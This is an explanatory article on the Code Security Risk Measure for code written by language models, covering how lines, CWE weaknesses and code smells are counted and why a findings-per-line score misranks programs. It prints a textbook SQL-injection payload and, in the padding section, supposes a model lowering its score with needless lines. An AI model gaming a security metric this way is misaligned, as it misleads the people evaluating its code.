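# Composite scores for the security risk of AI-generated code

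## What is counted: lines, weaknesses, vulnerabilities and smells

Some of the code that large language models write has flaws that an attacker can use. In an early comparison, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave five models the same prompts, covering situations where insecure code was likely, and found bugs in almost half of the resulting snippets. To compare models or ways of prompting, some researchers use a composite score, a single number that combines several counts. The clearest example is the Code Security Risk Measure (CSRM), which *Can We Trust Large Language Models Generated Code* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2024) defines as the number of security weaknesses and "code smells" combined, divided by the number of lines of code and multiplied by 100.

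Weaknesses, smells and lines all sound like things that anyone could count. Suppose, though, that a programmer asks a model for a Python function that finds a customer's orders for a given product, and the model returns this:

```python
def find_orders(conn, customer, product):
    # Return this customer's orders for one product
    limit = 100
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
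             + "' AND product = '" + product + "'")
    cursor = conn.cursor()

    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

Given a customer and a product, the function correctly returns the matching orders, but it is insecure because it inserts the product name directly into the database query. SQL, the language in which programs query databases, marks text with single quotes. A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` as the product closes the quotation early and adds a condition. The query then matches every row where the customer and product fit *or* where "a" equals "a". Since "a" always equals "a", it returns the whole table, including other customers' orders. This attack is called SQL injection, and this example comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*. A safe version would send the query text and the values to the database separately, so that a value can never run as a command.

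The other flaw is duller. The third line sets `limit` to 100, and no later line uses it.

Counted by hand, then: nine lines, one weakness (the injection) and one smell (the unused variable). Someone could reasonably dispute all three figures.

### Lines of code

Lines of code (LOC, with KLOC and MLOC for thousands and millions) stand for the size of a program, according to Samaritan's *Source Lines of Code*, a web page on the metric. The figure of nine is a count of physical lines, which includes the comment and the blank line. Non-comment lines, the ones that actually hold code, come to seven. Statements, the separate instructions in the program, come to six, because the assignment to `query` runs over two lines. (That total includes the `def` header, which another counter might leave out.)

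Formatting changes these figures a lot. A programmer can fit the function on fewer lines by deleting the comment and the blank line, putting the query on one line, and joining two short statements on one line with a semicolon. An automatic formatter can spread it over more lines by giving each of the three parameters its own line.

| Layout of the same function | Physical lines | Non-comment lines | Statements |
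|---|---|---|---|
| As the model returned it | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Packed | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| One parameter per line | 13 | 11 | 6 |

All three layouts behave the same way and have the same vulnerability. They also have the same number of statements, but building the query inside the call to `cursor.execute` would reduce that number to five without changing the behaviour. A line count therefore means little without its counting rule. Mohsin and colleagues define LOC as the total lines that the model generated, which leaves unclear whether comments and blank lines count.

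### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and severity

The word "weakness" has a semi-official meaning, which comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Version 5.0, from October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each has a number. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89.

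A CWE entry describes a *type* of flaw, and the unsafe query in `find_orders` is an *instance* of that type. A study that counts types gives the same figure to a program with one injectable query and a program with fifty, so most counts meant to measure the amount of insecurity use instances. But the number of instances depends on how a reviewer counts them. The function concatenates two values, `customer` and `product`, into its query, so a reviewer would find one weakness by counting unsafe queries and two by counting the routes by which hostile text can reach a query.

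An instance of a weakness is a vulnerability if somebody can exploit it, which may depend on things outside the function. An attacker can exploit the weakness if `product` comes from a search box on a public website, but not if the only caller is a nightly script that passes in the same fixed product name, even though the weakness is still in the code. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) similarly define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, causing damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

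Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public register of known vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of weakness, while a CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability in one specific product. Under the register's rules, those who assign CVE numbers should ask whether two problems could be fixed independently, and should give a single number when in doubt. Makers of code-scanning tools don't have to count the same way.

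The CVE Program also advises against assigning CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. Unreleased code that a model writes for an experiment therefore has no CVE records of its own, however insecure it is, though it may import a library that has some. The "vulnerabilities" that studies report in freshly generated code are nearly always suspected instances of CWE types.

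The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical". CVSS "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database's staff score only the built-in characteristics of a vulnerability. They leave out the threat, which changes with outside events, and the environment, meaning the particular organisation that runs the software. They also assume the worst where a vendor withholds information, so a vulnerability with no published details gets a 10.0.

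### Code smells, and where they overlap with weaknesses

A code smell is a sign of poor structure or practice that isn't necessarily an error, such as a very long function, a copied-and-pasted block or a leftover variable. Mohsin and colleagues describe smells as subtle, often hidden issues that point to design flaws and make later maintenance harder. They use a narrower term, "security code smells", for poor coding practices that could eventually lead to vulnerabilities. A standard example is a password written directly into the source code.

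That password also has a CWE number (CWE-798), which is where the trouble starts. Counting weaknesses and smells separately and then adding them makes sense only if the two categories are distinct, and they aren't. The leftover `limit` is a textbook smell. It is also an instance of CWE-563, "Assignment to Variable without Use", for which MITRE's *CWE-563* gives "Unused Variable" as an alternative name. Dead code, meaning code that can never run, is CWE-561. So the hand count of `find_orders` has at least three defensible versions:

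- one weakness and one smell, if the unused variable is only a smell;
- two weaknesses and no smells, if the CWE number takes precedence;
- two weaknesses and one smell, if one tool looks for CWE matches, another looks for smells, and nobody removes the duplicate.

Whether `limit` counts as a weakness depends on the definition. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives several meanings of *weakness*. `limit` easily fits one of them, "poor coding practices, as exemplified by CWEs", but does not fit another, a type of bug that someone can exploit to cause a security-relevant error.

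MITRE's CWE catalogue labels unused variables and dead code "Indirect", its term for quality issues that might make security flaws easier to introduce or harder to detect. The catalogue has a view for such entries, and MITRE forbids using some of them, including duplicated code, to label real-world vulnerabilities. Duplicated code is a concern because a programmer may fix a flaw in one copy and forget the other. A count of "CWEs found" can therefore include items that MITRE does not allow anyone to cite as the cause of an actual vulnerability.

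MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses includes source files with too many lines, listed as CWE-1080, a form of excessive complexity. Qt's *CWE-1080*, the documentation for one tool's version of the rule, gives a default threshold of 1,000 lines. File length can therefore affect both the numerator and the denominator of a score that divides weaknesses by lines.

A plain sum gives an injection and an unused variable the same weight of one. The public vulnerability database GCVE gives a rough idea of how different they are in practice. GCVE's *CWE-89* lists 28,436 vulnerability records for SQL injection, and its *CWE-563* lists four for unused variables. These totals don't show how likely each flaw is to cause a vulnerability, because nobody knows how many unused variables there are in the world's software, and people who file records usually name the direct cause of a break-in and leave out the clutter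 that helped to hide it. Still, a gap of about seven thousand to one is hard to explain by filing habits alone.

Smells can point to security flaws. One example is the "goto fail" bug in Apple's code for encrypted connections, which appears in MITRE's *CWE-561*. A misplaced `goto`, an instruction to jump elsewhere in the program, skipped part of the check on a website's certificate. An attacker between a user and a site could then intercept the traffic. The skipped lines had become dead code, and a warning about them would have pointed to the flaw. The unused `limit` may also be a small clue that the code was meant to cap the number of rows but doesn't.

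### How a static analyser produces findings

Reading thousands of generated programs by hand takes too long, so most counts come from a static analyser, a tool that searches code for suspect patterns without running it. In the usual method, as MITRE describes it, the tool builds a model of how data and control flow through the program, then looks for paths from a "source", where outside input enters, to a "sink", where the program passes data to another component. In `find_orders` the source is the parameter `product` and the sink is the call to `cursor.execute`. The path between them runs through `query`, and nothing along it neutralises a stray quotation mark, so the tool reports a finding. The unused variable is simpler to detect. According to MathWorks' *CWE Rule 563*, the analyser Polyspace checks for values that are written to a variable but never read afterwards.

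A finding can be a false alarm, or false positive. Suppose the website offers a menu of three products, and the server rejects any other value before it calls `find_orders`. The attack through `product` is then impossible, but an analyser that fails to recognise the check will still report a flaw. MITRE names unrecognised input checks as a typical cause of false positives. A miss, or false negative, is a real flaw that the tool does not report. It can happen when a custom function or outside library runs the SQL indirectly, especially if the analyser has no access to the library's code. For example, the analyser may miss a flaw if the code passes the query to an in-house helper instead of calling `cursor.execute(query)` directly.

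Tools are prone to both errors on generated code, because in an experiment the code often arrives as a fragment with no caller. The text then doesn't show whether `product` comes from a stranger or from a fixed list. A tool that treats every parameter as hostile will report the injection, and one that treats parameters as safe will not, so the count depends on a default setting. MITRE accepts that complete accuracy and coverage are not feasible. Researchers can measure how far short the tools fall on model-written code by checking findings against proofs and working attacks.

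### From counts to risk

In security, risk usually means the likelihood of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In an invented example, the injection has a one-in-ten chance of being exploited in a year and would cost the shop $200,000, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. The unused variable has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a $200 nuisance, so the expected loss is two cents. Neither likelihood nor harm can be determined from the nine lines alone, because both depend on who can reach the function and what is in the table. MITRE rates the likelihood for SQL injection in general as "High", and notes that in 2008 attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single injection string. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025), SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's list for that year, which drew on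 39,080 CVEs.

Write *p* for the likelihood that someone exploits a given flaw and *h* for the harm. The risk of a program is then roughly the sum of *p* × *h* over all its flaws. (Only roughly, because flaws combine, as they did in "goto fail".) That sum equals the number of flaws, *N*, times the average risk per flaw:

total risk = *N* × average of (*p* × *h*)

A count captures *N*, or tries to, and leaves the average out.

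This might not matter for ranking models if they all make much the same mix of mistakes, because the average is then about the same for all of them and the model with the higher count also carries the higher risk. But the ranking can come out backwards if one model leaves many unused variables and another leaves fewer flaws but more injectable queries. The counting rules are also not fixed. For `find_orders` exactly as the model returned it, two findings over nine physical lines make 22 per hundred lines, and three findings over six statements make 50 per hundred statements. Can any combination of these counts represent security risk well enough to rank models correctly?

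## The Code Security Risk Measure and the study that introduced it

The Code Security Risk Measure (CSRM) is a simple score that divides the total number of findings by the number of lines of code. Mohsin and colleagues, most of them at Edith Cowan University in Australia, devised it while testing whether a language model writes safer code when its prompt contains examples of secure code.

### Sixty programs

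The team tested four tools that were popular at the time. Two were chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard (which Google has since renamed Gemini). The other two, GitHub Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, worked inside a code editor and completed what the programmer had started. Each tool attempted five problems:

- in C++, matching text against a pattern in which `*` stands for any sequence of characters;
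- in C++, merging two sorted lists that the program reads from files;
- in C++, removing duplicate email addresses from a database table with SQL;
- in C#, a contact manager with an MVC (Model-View-Controller) design, which keeps the data, the display and the handling of requests in separate parts;
- in Python, a web API for news, through which other programs can add, read, change and delete articles.

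The authors group the three C++ problems together as "data structures and algorithms".

Every tool attempted every problem at three prompt levels. A zero-shot prompt only described the task. A one-shot prompt added one example of secure coding, and a few-shot prompt added at least two. The paper illustrates the levels with password storage. At the zero-shot level, the model writes a function that hashes a password, turning it into a scrambled value of fixed length. The one-shot example adds a "salt", extra data mixed into the password so an attacker can't look the result up in a precomputed table. The few-shot examples add a unique salt, encryption and checks on user input, and give some reasoning for why a salt alone is not enough.

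The study used four tools, five problems and three levels, which gives 60 programs. This matches the paper's list of tasks, which has 12 programs per problem. The main text describes 60 experiments "for each problem set", which would be several times as many and is probably a mistake.

Each combination had only one program, which is very little evidence because language models give different answers to the same prompt. ChatGPT's pattern matcher had five weaknesses with no example and three with one example. The example may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes a testing framework that deals with this problem by generating several programs for each exercise and model.

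The tools also didn't get the same input. The chatbots received written instructions, while the two editor tools worked from comments and partly written code. That is how people used them, but a difference between ChatGPT and Copilot could come from the form of the prompt.

### Scanners and reviewers

The team searched for weaknesses using a code analyser from the security company Snyk, a scanner from Amazon, and Sixth, an analyser that uses a GPT language model. The Snyk and Amazon scanners found about 80% of the vulnerabilities. Amazon was one of the four companies under test, and its scanner came with CodeWhisperer. This could have favoured CodeWhisperer if Amazon had trained it to avoid the patterns that the scanner looks for, but the results don't show whether this happened. Mohsin and colleagues also don't explain how they handled flaws that two scanners both reported.

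Reviewers identified the smells by reading code. They looked only at few-shot programs, on the reasoning that a manual review could catch subtler problems that the scanners had missed. The paper doesn't report the number of reviewers or how often they agreed.

### What the prompts changed

With no security examples, the scanners found these weaknesses:

| Tool | Pattern matching | Sorted lists | SQL duplicates | MVC app | Web API | Total |
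|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 26 |
| Google Bard | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| GitHub Copilot | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 29 |
| CodeWhisperer | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 29 |
| All four | 21 | 19 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 107 |

The paper's text repeatedly gives the total as 111. Its counts for Copilot and CodeWhisperer, 29 each, match the table, so the four extra weaknesses would have to belong to ChatGPT or Bard.

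Mohsin and colleagues then report how far the counts fell between the zero-shot and few-shot programs. The average reduction was 38% for Copilot, 34% for ChatGPT, 23% for Bard and 6% for CodeWhisperer, although the count for Bard's pattern matcher rose by 75%. The researchers conclude that security examples help, though unevenly, and that no tool became safe.

Some of these percentages are inconsistent with the table. The study reports a 57.14% reduction for Bard on the MVC task, which is four sevenths, so the starting count should be seven, but the table lists five. For CodeWhisperer's web API, it reports a 57% reduction from a starting count of six, but removing three of six weaknesses would be a 50% reduction and removing four would be 67%. Copilot's five separate results are reductions of 75%, 33%, 25% and 0% and an increase of 17%, which average to a 23% reduction, not 38%.

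The general finding that security examples in a prompt help is probably still right. But the study's counts are small, so errors of one or two are large relative to them, and CSRM uses the same counts.

### Two formulas and a worked example

The paper gives the measure in two forms. The first is for a single body of code:

CSRM = (Σ (CWEs + CSmell) / Σ LOC) × 100

Here "CWEs" and "CSmell" are the counts of weaknesses and smells. The second form is for programs with several modules:

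CSRM = (Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (CWEᵢ + CSmellᵢ) / Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ LOCⱼ) × 100

Take an invented contact manager with three files:

| File | Weaknesses | Smells | Lines | Findings per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 2 | 15 | 20.0 |
| View | 0 | 1 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Controller | 3 | 3 | 60 | 10.0 |
| Whole program | 4 | 6 | 120 | 8.3 |

The formula adds across the files before dividing, so the CSRM is 10 ÷ 120 × 100, or 8.3. This pooled ratio gives long files more weight than short ones. Averaging the three files' separate scores would give 10.7.

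The second formula sums findings over modules 1 to *n* and lines over modules 1 to *m*, without requiring *n* and *m* to be equal. If the reviewers skipped the controller while its 60 lines stayed in the denominator, its three smells would not be counted and the score would fall to 5.8. Both sums are presumably meant to cover the same files, but the paper would be clearer if it said so, because at one point it describes the manual review as covering "selected programs".

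### The published scores

Mohsin and colleagues plot the scores in a chart and mention a few in the text. ChatGPT has about 20% on data structures and algorithms, and Bard has 14% on the web API. Copilot has 8% on both the SQL and MVC tasks, while CodeWhisperer has 13% on SQL and 10% on MVC.

The percent sign is misleading, because a CSRM of 20% means twenty findings per hundred lines. It doesn't mean that a fifth of the lines are faulty, since several findings can fall on the same line, or that there is a 20% chance of a break-in. The score can also exceed 100%. For example, a one-line program that contains both an injectable query and a hard-coded password has a CSRM of 200%.

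One finding for every five lines is a lot, and it would be useful to know what the findings were and how long the programs were. The paper's text includes no line counts, so readers can't recompute any of the scores.

Most of the quoted scores can't be compared with each other either. ChatGPT's 20% is for algorithms in C++ and Bard's 14% is for a web API in Python. Only Copilot and CodeWhisperer have figures for the same tasks, and CodeWhisperer looks worse on both.

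The SQL task shows how little we can conclude from that gap. Copilot started with four weaknesses and CodeWhisperer with five, and the paper reports a 0% reduction for both, so the few-shot programs should also have four and five, a difference of 25%. The scores of 8 and 13 differ by more than 60%, and the rest of that difference must come from smells, program length or both. Suppose each program had four smells. Copilot's score would then imply 8 findings in 100 lines, and CodeWhisperer's would imply 9 findings in about 69 lines. In this invented but ordinary case, CodeWhisperer's program has one more finding than Copilot's, and most of its worse score comes from being shorter.

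The authors also fit trend lines to the scores. For the two chatbots, the line falls from 15% on algorithms to 11% on the web API, and the authors suggest that chatbots may be better suited to web APIs. For the two editor tools, the line rises slightly, to just over 10%. But the horizontal axis of this regression is a list of programming tasks, which have no natural order, and reordering them would change the slopes. The tasks also differ in language, so a fall from C++ algorithms to a Python API might reflect the language as much as the kind of program. Even on the web API, the two groups are nearly equal.

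### Severity

According to Mohsin and colleagues, a higher CSRM score indicates a greater risk of exploitation. They also say that CSRM "considers both the severity and frequency of occurrence of these indicators", but they are wrong about severity. The formula has no term for it, and each finding adds exactly one, however severe it is.

This omission is strange because the team had already graded the findings by severity. They list 7 high-severity vulnerabilities for Copilot and 33 for CodeWhisperer, with CodeWhisperer's concentrated in algorithms and web APIs. A risk score should reflect that difference. They describe ChatGPT's vulnerabilities as mostly low or medium (26 and 21) and mainly from the algorithm tasks, yet ChatGPT on algorithms has the highest score they quote.

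The comparison is somewhat loose because CSRM covers only few-shot code, while the severity figures seem to cover all three prompt levels. Copilot's add up to 63, against 29 in its zero-shot programs. Still, the tool with the most findings per line may not be the one with the most dangerous findings.

The same problem can appear in a single program. Copilot's first version of the news API hard-coded its access keys (CWE-798). Given one security example, it loaded the keys from a file. Given several, it introduced a hard-coded password (CWE-259), which the authors grade as less severe. The CSRM does not change if a milder flaw replaces a serious one and everything else stays the same.

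As for exploitation, the experiment didn't test it. Nobody attacked the programs.

### Smells that are weaknesses

The overlap between smells and weaknesses extends beyond unused variables. The paper lists a selection of twelve smells, three for each tool. Two of them are "SQL Injection Vulnerability" and "Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)", a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Both are among the best-known entries in the CWE catalogue, and the paper cites their numbers, CWE-89 and CWE-79. Three more are forms of missing input validation, which is listed as a weakness (CWE-20) in the zero-shot results. A sixth is a program that opens any file the user names, which is close to path traversal (CWE-22), also listed among the weaknesses.

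At least half of the printed smells could therefore have gone in the other column. This affects the sum only if a scanner and a reviewer reported the same flaw, but the paper describes no step for removing such duplicates.

The severity breakdowns for vulnerabilities and smells have some matching counts. ChatGPT has 21 medium-severity items in both, Bard has 10 high-severity items in both, and Copilot has 7 high-severity items in both. This could be a coincidence, or some of the same items, or just the same numbers, may have ended up in both lists.

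Several of the smells are debatable. The authors describe CodeWhisperer's SQL injection as "direct binding" of user input to SQL statements. In database programming, binding a value usually means sending it separately from the query, which is the standard defence against injection. Without the code, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found a real flaw or mistook the defence for one. ChatGPT gets a high-severity smell for opening a file whose name comes from the user, but the task may have required this, since one of the algorithm tasks is to merge lists from input files.

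These judgements by unnamed reviewers could affect the score more than the scanners' findings. Copilot's code has 32 smells (7 high, 16 medium and 9 low). Applying the reported reductions to its zero-shot counts leaves about 21 weaknesses in its few-shot programs. If the smell figures cover the same five programs, smells make up about 60% of what CSRM counts for Copilot.

The paper is inconsistent about which tool had the most code smells. In the results section, Bard consistently has the highest number, with a maximum of nine on the sorted-list task, while CodeWhisperer and Copilot have fewer. In the discussion section, however, CodeWhisperer has "the highest and most variable code smell counts". The severity breakdown fits the results section better, with 30 smells for CodeWhisperer and 32 for Copilot.

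### No score for the prompts

The experiment compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts, but the study calculates CSRM only for the few-shot code, so there is no zero-shot score to compare it with. Calculating one would have required a review of the zero-shot programs for smells, which nobody had done. The claim that security examples reduce vulnerabilities therefore rests entirely on the scanners' raw counts.

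A before-and-after comparison would also have been hard to interpret, because security examples tend to make programs longer and extra lines lower the CSRM by themselves. Bard's few-shot list program, for instance, gained a separate function to check that its input was a whole number. Some of any improvement in the score would therefore have come from the added length.

### The case for a single number

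Mohsin and colleagues combine the counts because they want a standard way to assess generated code. They argue that one score helps developers and organisations decide what to repair first and compare code across different sets of problems.

The second reason is stronger because a web API with ten endpoints needs more code than a pattern matcher and gives a model more chances to make mistakes, so comparing raw counts would unfairly penalize the API. Some adjustment for size is reasonable, and lines of code are easy to count. A team with fifty generated programs and two reviewers could also use a rough score to decide which programs to review first.

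CSRM is less convincing as a guide to repairs. The paper describes it as directing remedial work "by identifying specific vulnerabilities", but a score of 13 doesn't identify any. The list of findings used to calculate the score does, and a developer would do better to sort that list by severity than to add it up.

Mohsin and colleagues sensibly caution that numerical metrics like CSRM are "indicative" and that readers should consider them alongside the more nuanced improvements that the security examples bring. OWASP, the software security foundation whose standards they used to write their prompts, gives a stronger warning in *CRV2 MetricsCodeRev*, a page of code-review guidance. OWASP objects that defect density, the general name for a measure like CSRM, counts minor issues and major security flaws the same. "Security of code can not be judged accurately using defect density alone," it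 writes. OWASP also leaves comments and blank space out of its line count.

### After 2024

Mohsin and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 18 June 2024 and noted that they had submitted it to an Elsevier journal. A journal version doesn't seem to have followed. A year later, dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed the work only as a preprint on its page *Ahmad Mohsin*. The lack of a journal version doesn't discredit the paper, but peer reviewers might well have caught the table that doesn't add up.

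Other researchers have cited the paper but apparently have not used its measure. *Secure-Instruct* (2025), which presents an automated way to create training data for secure code generation, includes it in its references. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large study of public repositories, does account for code size, but it uses its own ratio, the average number of lines per CWE, where higher is better. This ratio excludes smells, so a program with four weaknesses in 100 lines would have 25 lines per CWE regardless of how many smells it contained.

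According to Egli and Balebako, there was no agreed method for comparing the security of human-written and model-written code as of June 2026. Their framework checks whether a program works before examining its security. It records correctness, complexity, function length and static analyser findings separately, and does not combine them into a score.

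## What a findings-per-line score rewards and penalises

Write *W* for the number of weaknesses in a program, *C* for the number of code smells and *L* for the number of lines. CSRM is then

*S* = 100 × (*W* + *C*) / *L*

In an invented example, one program has 2 weaknesses and 3 smells in 100 lines and scores 5.0, while another has 3 weaknesses and 5 smells in 200 lines and scores 4.0. A lower score should mean less risk, yet the lower-scoring program has more weaknesses and more smells.

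### Padding

Suppose the longer program is the shorter one with another 100 lines added. The old half has five findings and the new half has three. The new lines have fewer findings than the old ones, so they lower the score, even though every old flaw is still there.

If a program has *F* findings in *L* lines and gains *l* lines with *f* findings, its new density (*F* + *f*)/(*L* + *l*) is below the old density *F*/*L* exactly when *f*/*l* is below *F*/*L*. Adding a single line therefore lowers *S* on average if the line's expected number of findings is below the current density. At a score of 5.0, that covers any line with less than a one-in-twenty chance of adding a finding. Closing brackets, log messages and type declarations are all well below that threshold.

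Adding blank lines is even easier, and 25 of them lower the 100-line program's score from 5.0 to 4.0. Layout also changes the score. `find_orders`, which has two findings, scores 50 when packed into 4 lines, 22 on its original 9 and 15 when spread over 13. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a comparison of several chatbots, counts only non-empty lines and treats the comments that models add as irrelevant to security. Leaving out blank lines and comments prevents the easiest padding, and counting statements also removes the benefit of breaking one expression over five lines. Under either method, a model can still lower its score by writing needless log messages.

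The score also penalises removing redundant code. If a developer deletes 20 harmless but redundant lines from the 100-line program, its score rises from 5.0 to 6.25, even though most programmers would say the program had improved.

If a program's score is *S*, it takes 100/*S* clean lines to offset one new finding, so the worse the score, the less padding it takes to hide another flaw. At a score of 5.0, adding 20 clean lines along with a new injection flaw leaves the score unchanged. At 20, roughly what Mohsin and colleagues report for ChatGPT's algorithms, five lines are enough.

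Some models write more code than others, so this matters even if no one pads on purpose. A developer who trained or chose models by *S* would favour wordy ones. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, expect this sort of distortion to be common wherever managers rely on poorly validated measures.

### A density is not an amount

*Property-based Software Engineering Measurement*, by Briand, Morasca and Basili, defines a measure of size by three properties. It is never negative, it is zero for an empty system, and the sizes of parts with nothing in common add up to the size of the whole. Adding something therefore can't make the total smaller. Lines of code, volume and weight all meet this definition, and a plain count of findings would too.

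*S* is not additive, so two separate modules that each score 5.0 make a program that also scores 5.0. If a model writes the same vulnerable function twice under two names, the score stays the same while the number of places to attack doubles. Kaner and Bond compare defect density to physical density, which has to be calculated from mass and volume. Total risk is like the dose of poison a person gets from polluted water, which depends on how much they drink as well as on the concentration.

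This doesn't make a density illegitimate. Meneely, Smith and Williams (2010), in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, collected 47 criteria for a valid software metric from 20 papers, and some of the criteria contradict each other. One of them says that a metric should never fall when a programmer joins two pieces of code. *S* fails it, but so does any average, and Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton (1995), in *Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation*, reject the criterion because it presupposes a particular type of scale. (Morasca, Briand and colleagues, in *Comments on "Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation"*, replied that properties which define a measure may well restrict its scale.)

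A more damaging test comes from an IEEE standard, summarised by Kaner and Bond, which requires a metric to rank things in the same order as the quality it represents. If the 200-line program contains all of the 100-line one, it has a lower score but a higher risk, unless the new lines guard the old flaws. *S* can therefore measure the density of findings well and still rank programs wrongly by total risk.

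The same distinction applies to the ratio of two scores. If the researchers used the same counting rules for both, a program that scores 10 has twice as many findings per line as one that scores 5, but it is not necessarily twice as risky. Kaner and Bond use the term construct validity for whether a measurement captures what its user thinks it does. Their example is a lecturer who consistently applies a clear rule, grading students by how close they sit to the front, which has nothing to do with their work.

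### One unused variable for one injection

A developer could edit the 100-line program with 2 weaknesses and 3 smells without changing its length, replacing a line that sets an unused variable with a useful line and rewriting a safe database query so that it becomes vulnerable to injection. The program would then have 3 weaknesses and 2 smells, but its score would still be 5.0.

The formula has no explicit weights, but it still reflects an opinion about which flaws matter. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), written for people who rank countries, explains that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'", because giving everything the same weight is itself a judgement about worth. The weights in a sum act as rates of exchange, and *S* counts one smell of any kind as equal to one weakness of any kind.

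The more numerous kind of finding then tends to decide the ranking. Suppose two models each write 1,000 lines:

| Model | Weaknesses | Smells | *S* | *S* if a weakness counts as three smells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Model B has twice as many weaknesses as model A but the better CSRM. The two tie if a weakness counts as two smells, and A wins if it counts as more. Few security engineers would count an average weakness as less than two smells, so hardly any would defend the weight that puts B ahead. An analyser's maker can also accidentally make weaknesses matter less by adding twenty new style rules, because smells then make up more of the total.

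The OECD handbook recommends doing this kind of calculation on a larger scale, by recomputing the ranking under other plausible weights and reporting how far it moves. A composite score deserves more trust if its ranking changes little under these tests. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs.

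Other ways of combining the counts allow less compensation, but the standard one, the geometric mean, has the wrong effect here. In the handbook's example, one country has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another has four sixes. Addition makes them equal. A geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes the fourth root, gives 2.14 and 6, so one excellent result can't make up for three terrible ones. But lower is better for counts of findings, so the same formula would favour code with 21 findings in one category and one in each of the others over code with six in each.

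A geometric mean works when high values are good, but weaknesses and smells are bad, so its effect reverses. A program with nine weaknesses and one smell would score 3 and look safer than a program with five of each, which would score 5. A program with fifty injection flaws and no smells would score zero, the best possible result. A simple rule, comparing programs by weaknesses first and using smells only to break ties, prevents fewer smells from offsetting more weaknesses. The handbook likewise suggests non-compensatory methods when a gain on one goal shouldn't make up for a loss on another.

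### Counting one flaw twice

If a scanner reports a hard-coded password as a weakness and a reviewer lists it again as a smell, a 100-line program with four distinct flaws scores 5.0 instead of 4.0. The password then counts twice as much as an injection flaw that only the scanner reported. The OECD handbook describes the same problem in country rankings, where two indicators that measure the same thing give it their combined weight.

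This duplication is a problem because it inflates some models' scores more than others. Only some kinds of flaw fall into both categories, so the score of a model that tends to hard-code passwords would be inflated more than that of a model that tends to write past the end of a buffer.

Several findings can also have a single cause. If a web application sends eight queries through one faulty helper function, one analyser may report the helper once, while another reports all eight routes to the database. Fixing the helper would remove all eight. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) limits such repetition by counting each pair of a feature and a security rule at most once per program. Five injectable queries in the search feature count as one vulnerability, and an injectable query in the login feature adds another. However, a search feature with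 fifty separate injectable queries then counts the same as one with a single injectable query.

Distinct flaws can occur together. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) generated 3,700 snippets by having five open models answer 148 prompts five times each. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each snippet against nine security checks and found at least one failure in 2,545. About 26% of these flawed snippets had hard-coded credentials, compared with 57% of those with weak cryptography. Hard-coded credentials and missing authorisation checks appeared together in 226 snippets, more often than any other pair.

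Some of this clustering probably comes from the tasks. A model writing a login page can get passwords, encryption and authorisation wrong, none of which come up in a sorting function. Prompts about authentication did lead to more kinds of failure.

Counting related findings separately is not in itself double counting. Weak encryption and a hard-coded password need separate repairs, and the OECD handbook cautions against treating every correlation as redundancy. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website are strongly correlated (0.88) but may well capture different things. However, ten findings in one login page are weaker evidence of how a model usually writes code than ten findings in ten unrelated programs, so a margin of error calculated as if all findings were independent will be too narrow.

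A sum can also understate the danger. Weak password hashing does limited harm while the password table stays private, and an injection flaw that exposes the table does less harm if the hashing is strong. Together, the two flaws give an attacker the passwords. The handbook notes that a sum assumes no such interactions, and cites laboratory work in which several acidifying pollutants together damaged plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. *S* can therefore count one password twice and miss the extra danger of a combination, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

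### Pooled and averaged ratios

Because CSRM is a pooled ratio, it can reverse a comparison. Suppose models X and Y each complete the same two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Pooled ratio | Average of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 in 100 lines (10.0) | 4 in 100 lines (4.0) | 14 in 200 lines (7.0) | 7.0 |
| Y | 27 in 300 lines (9.0) | 3 in 100 lines (3.0) | 30 in 400 lines (7.5) | 6.0 |

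Y has the lower density on both tasks but the higher density overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. The pooled ratio weights each task by the number of lines the model wrote for it. Task 1, the harder task, has densities around 10 and makes up three quarters of Y's code but only half of X's, so it counts for more in Y's overall density.

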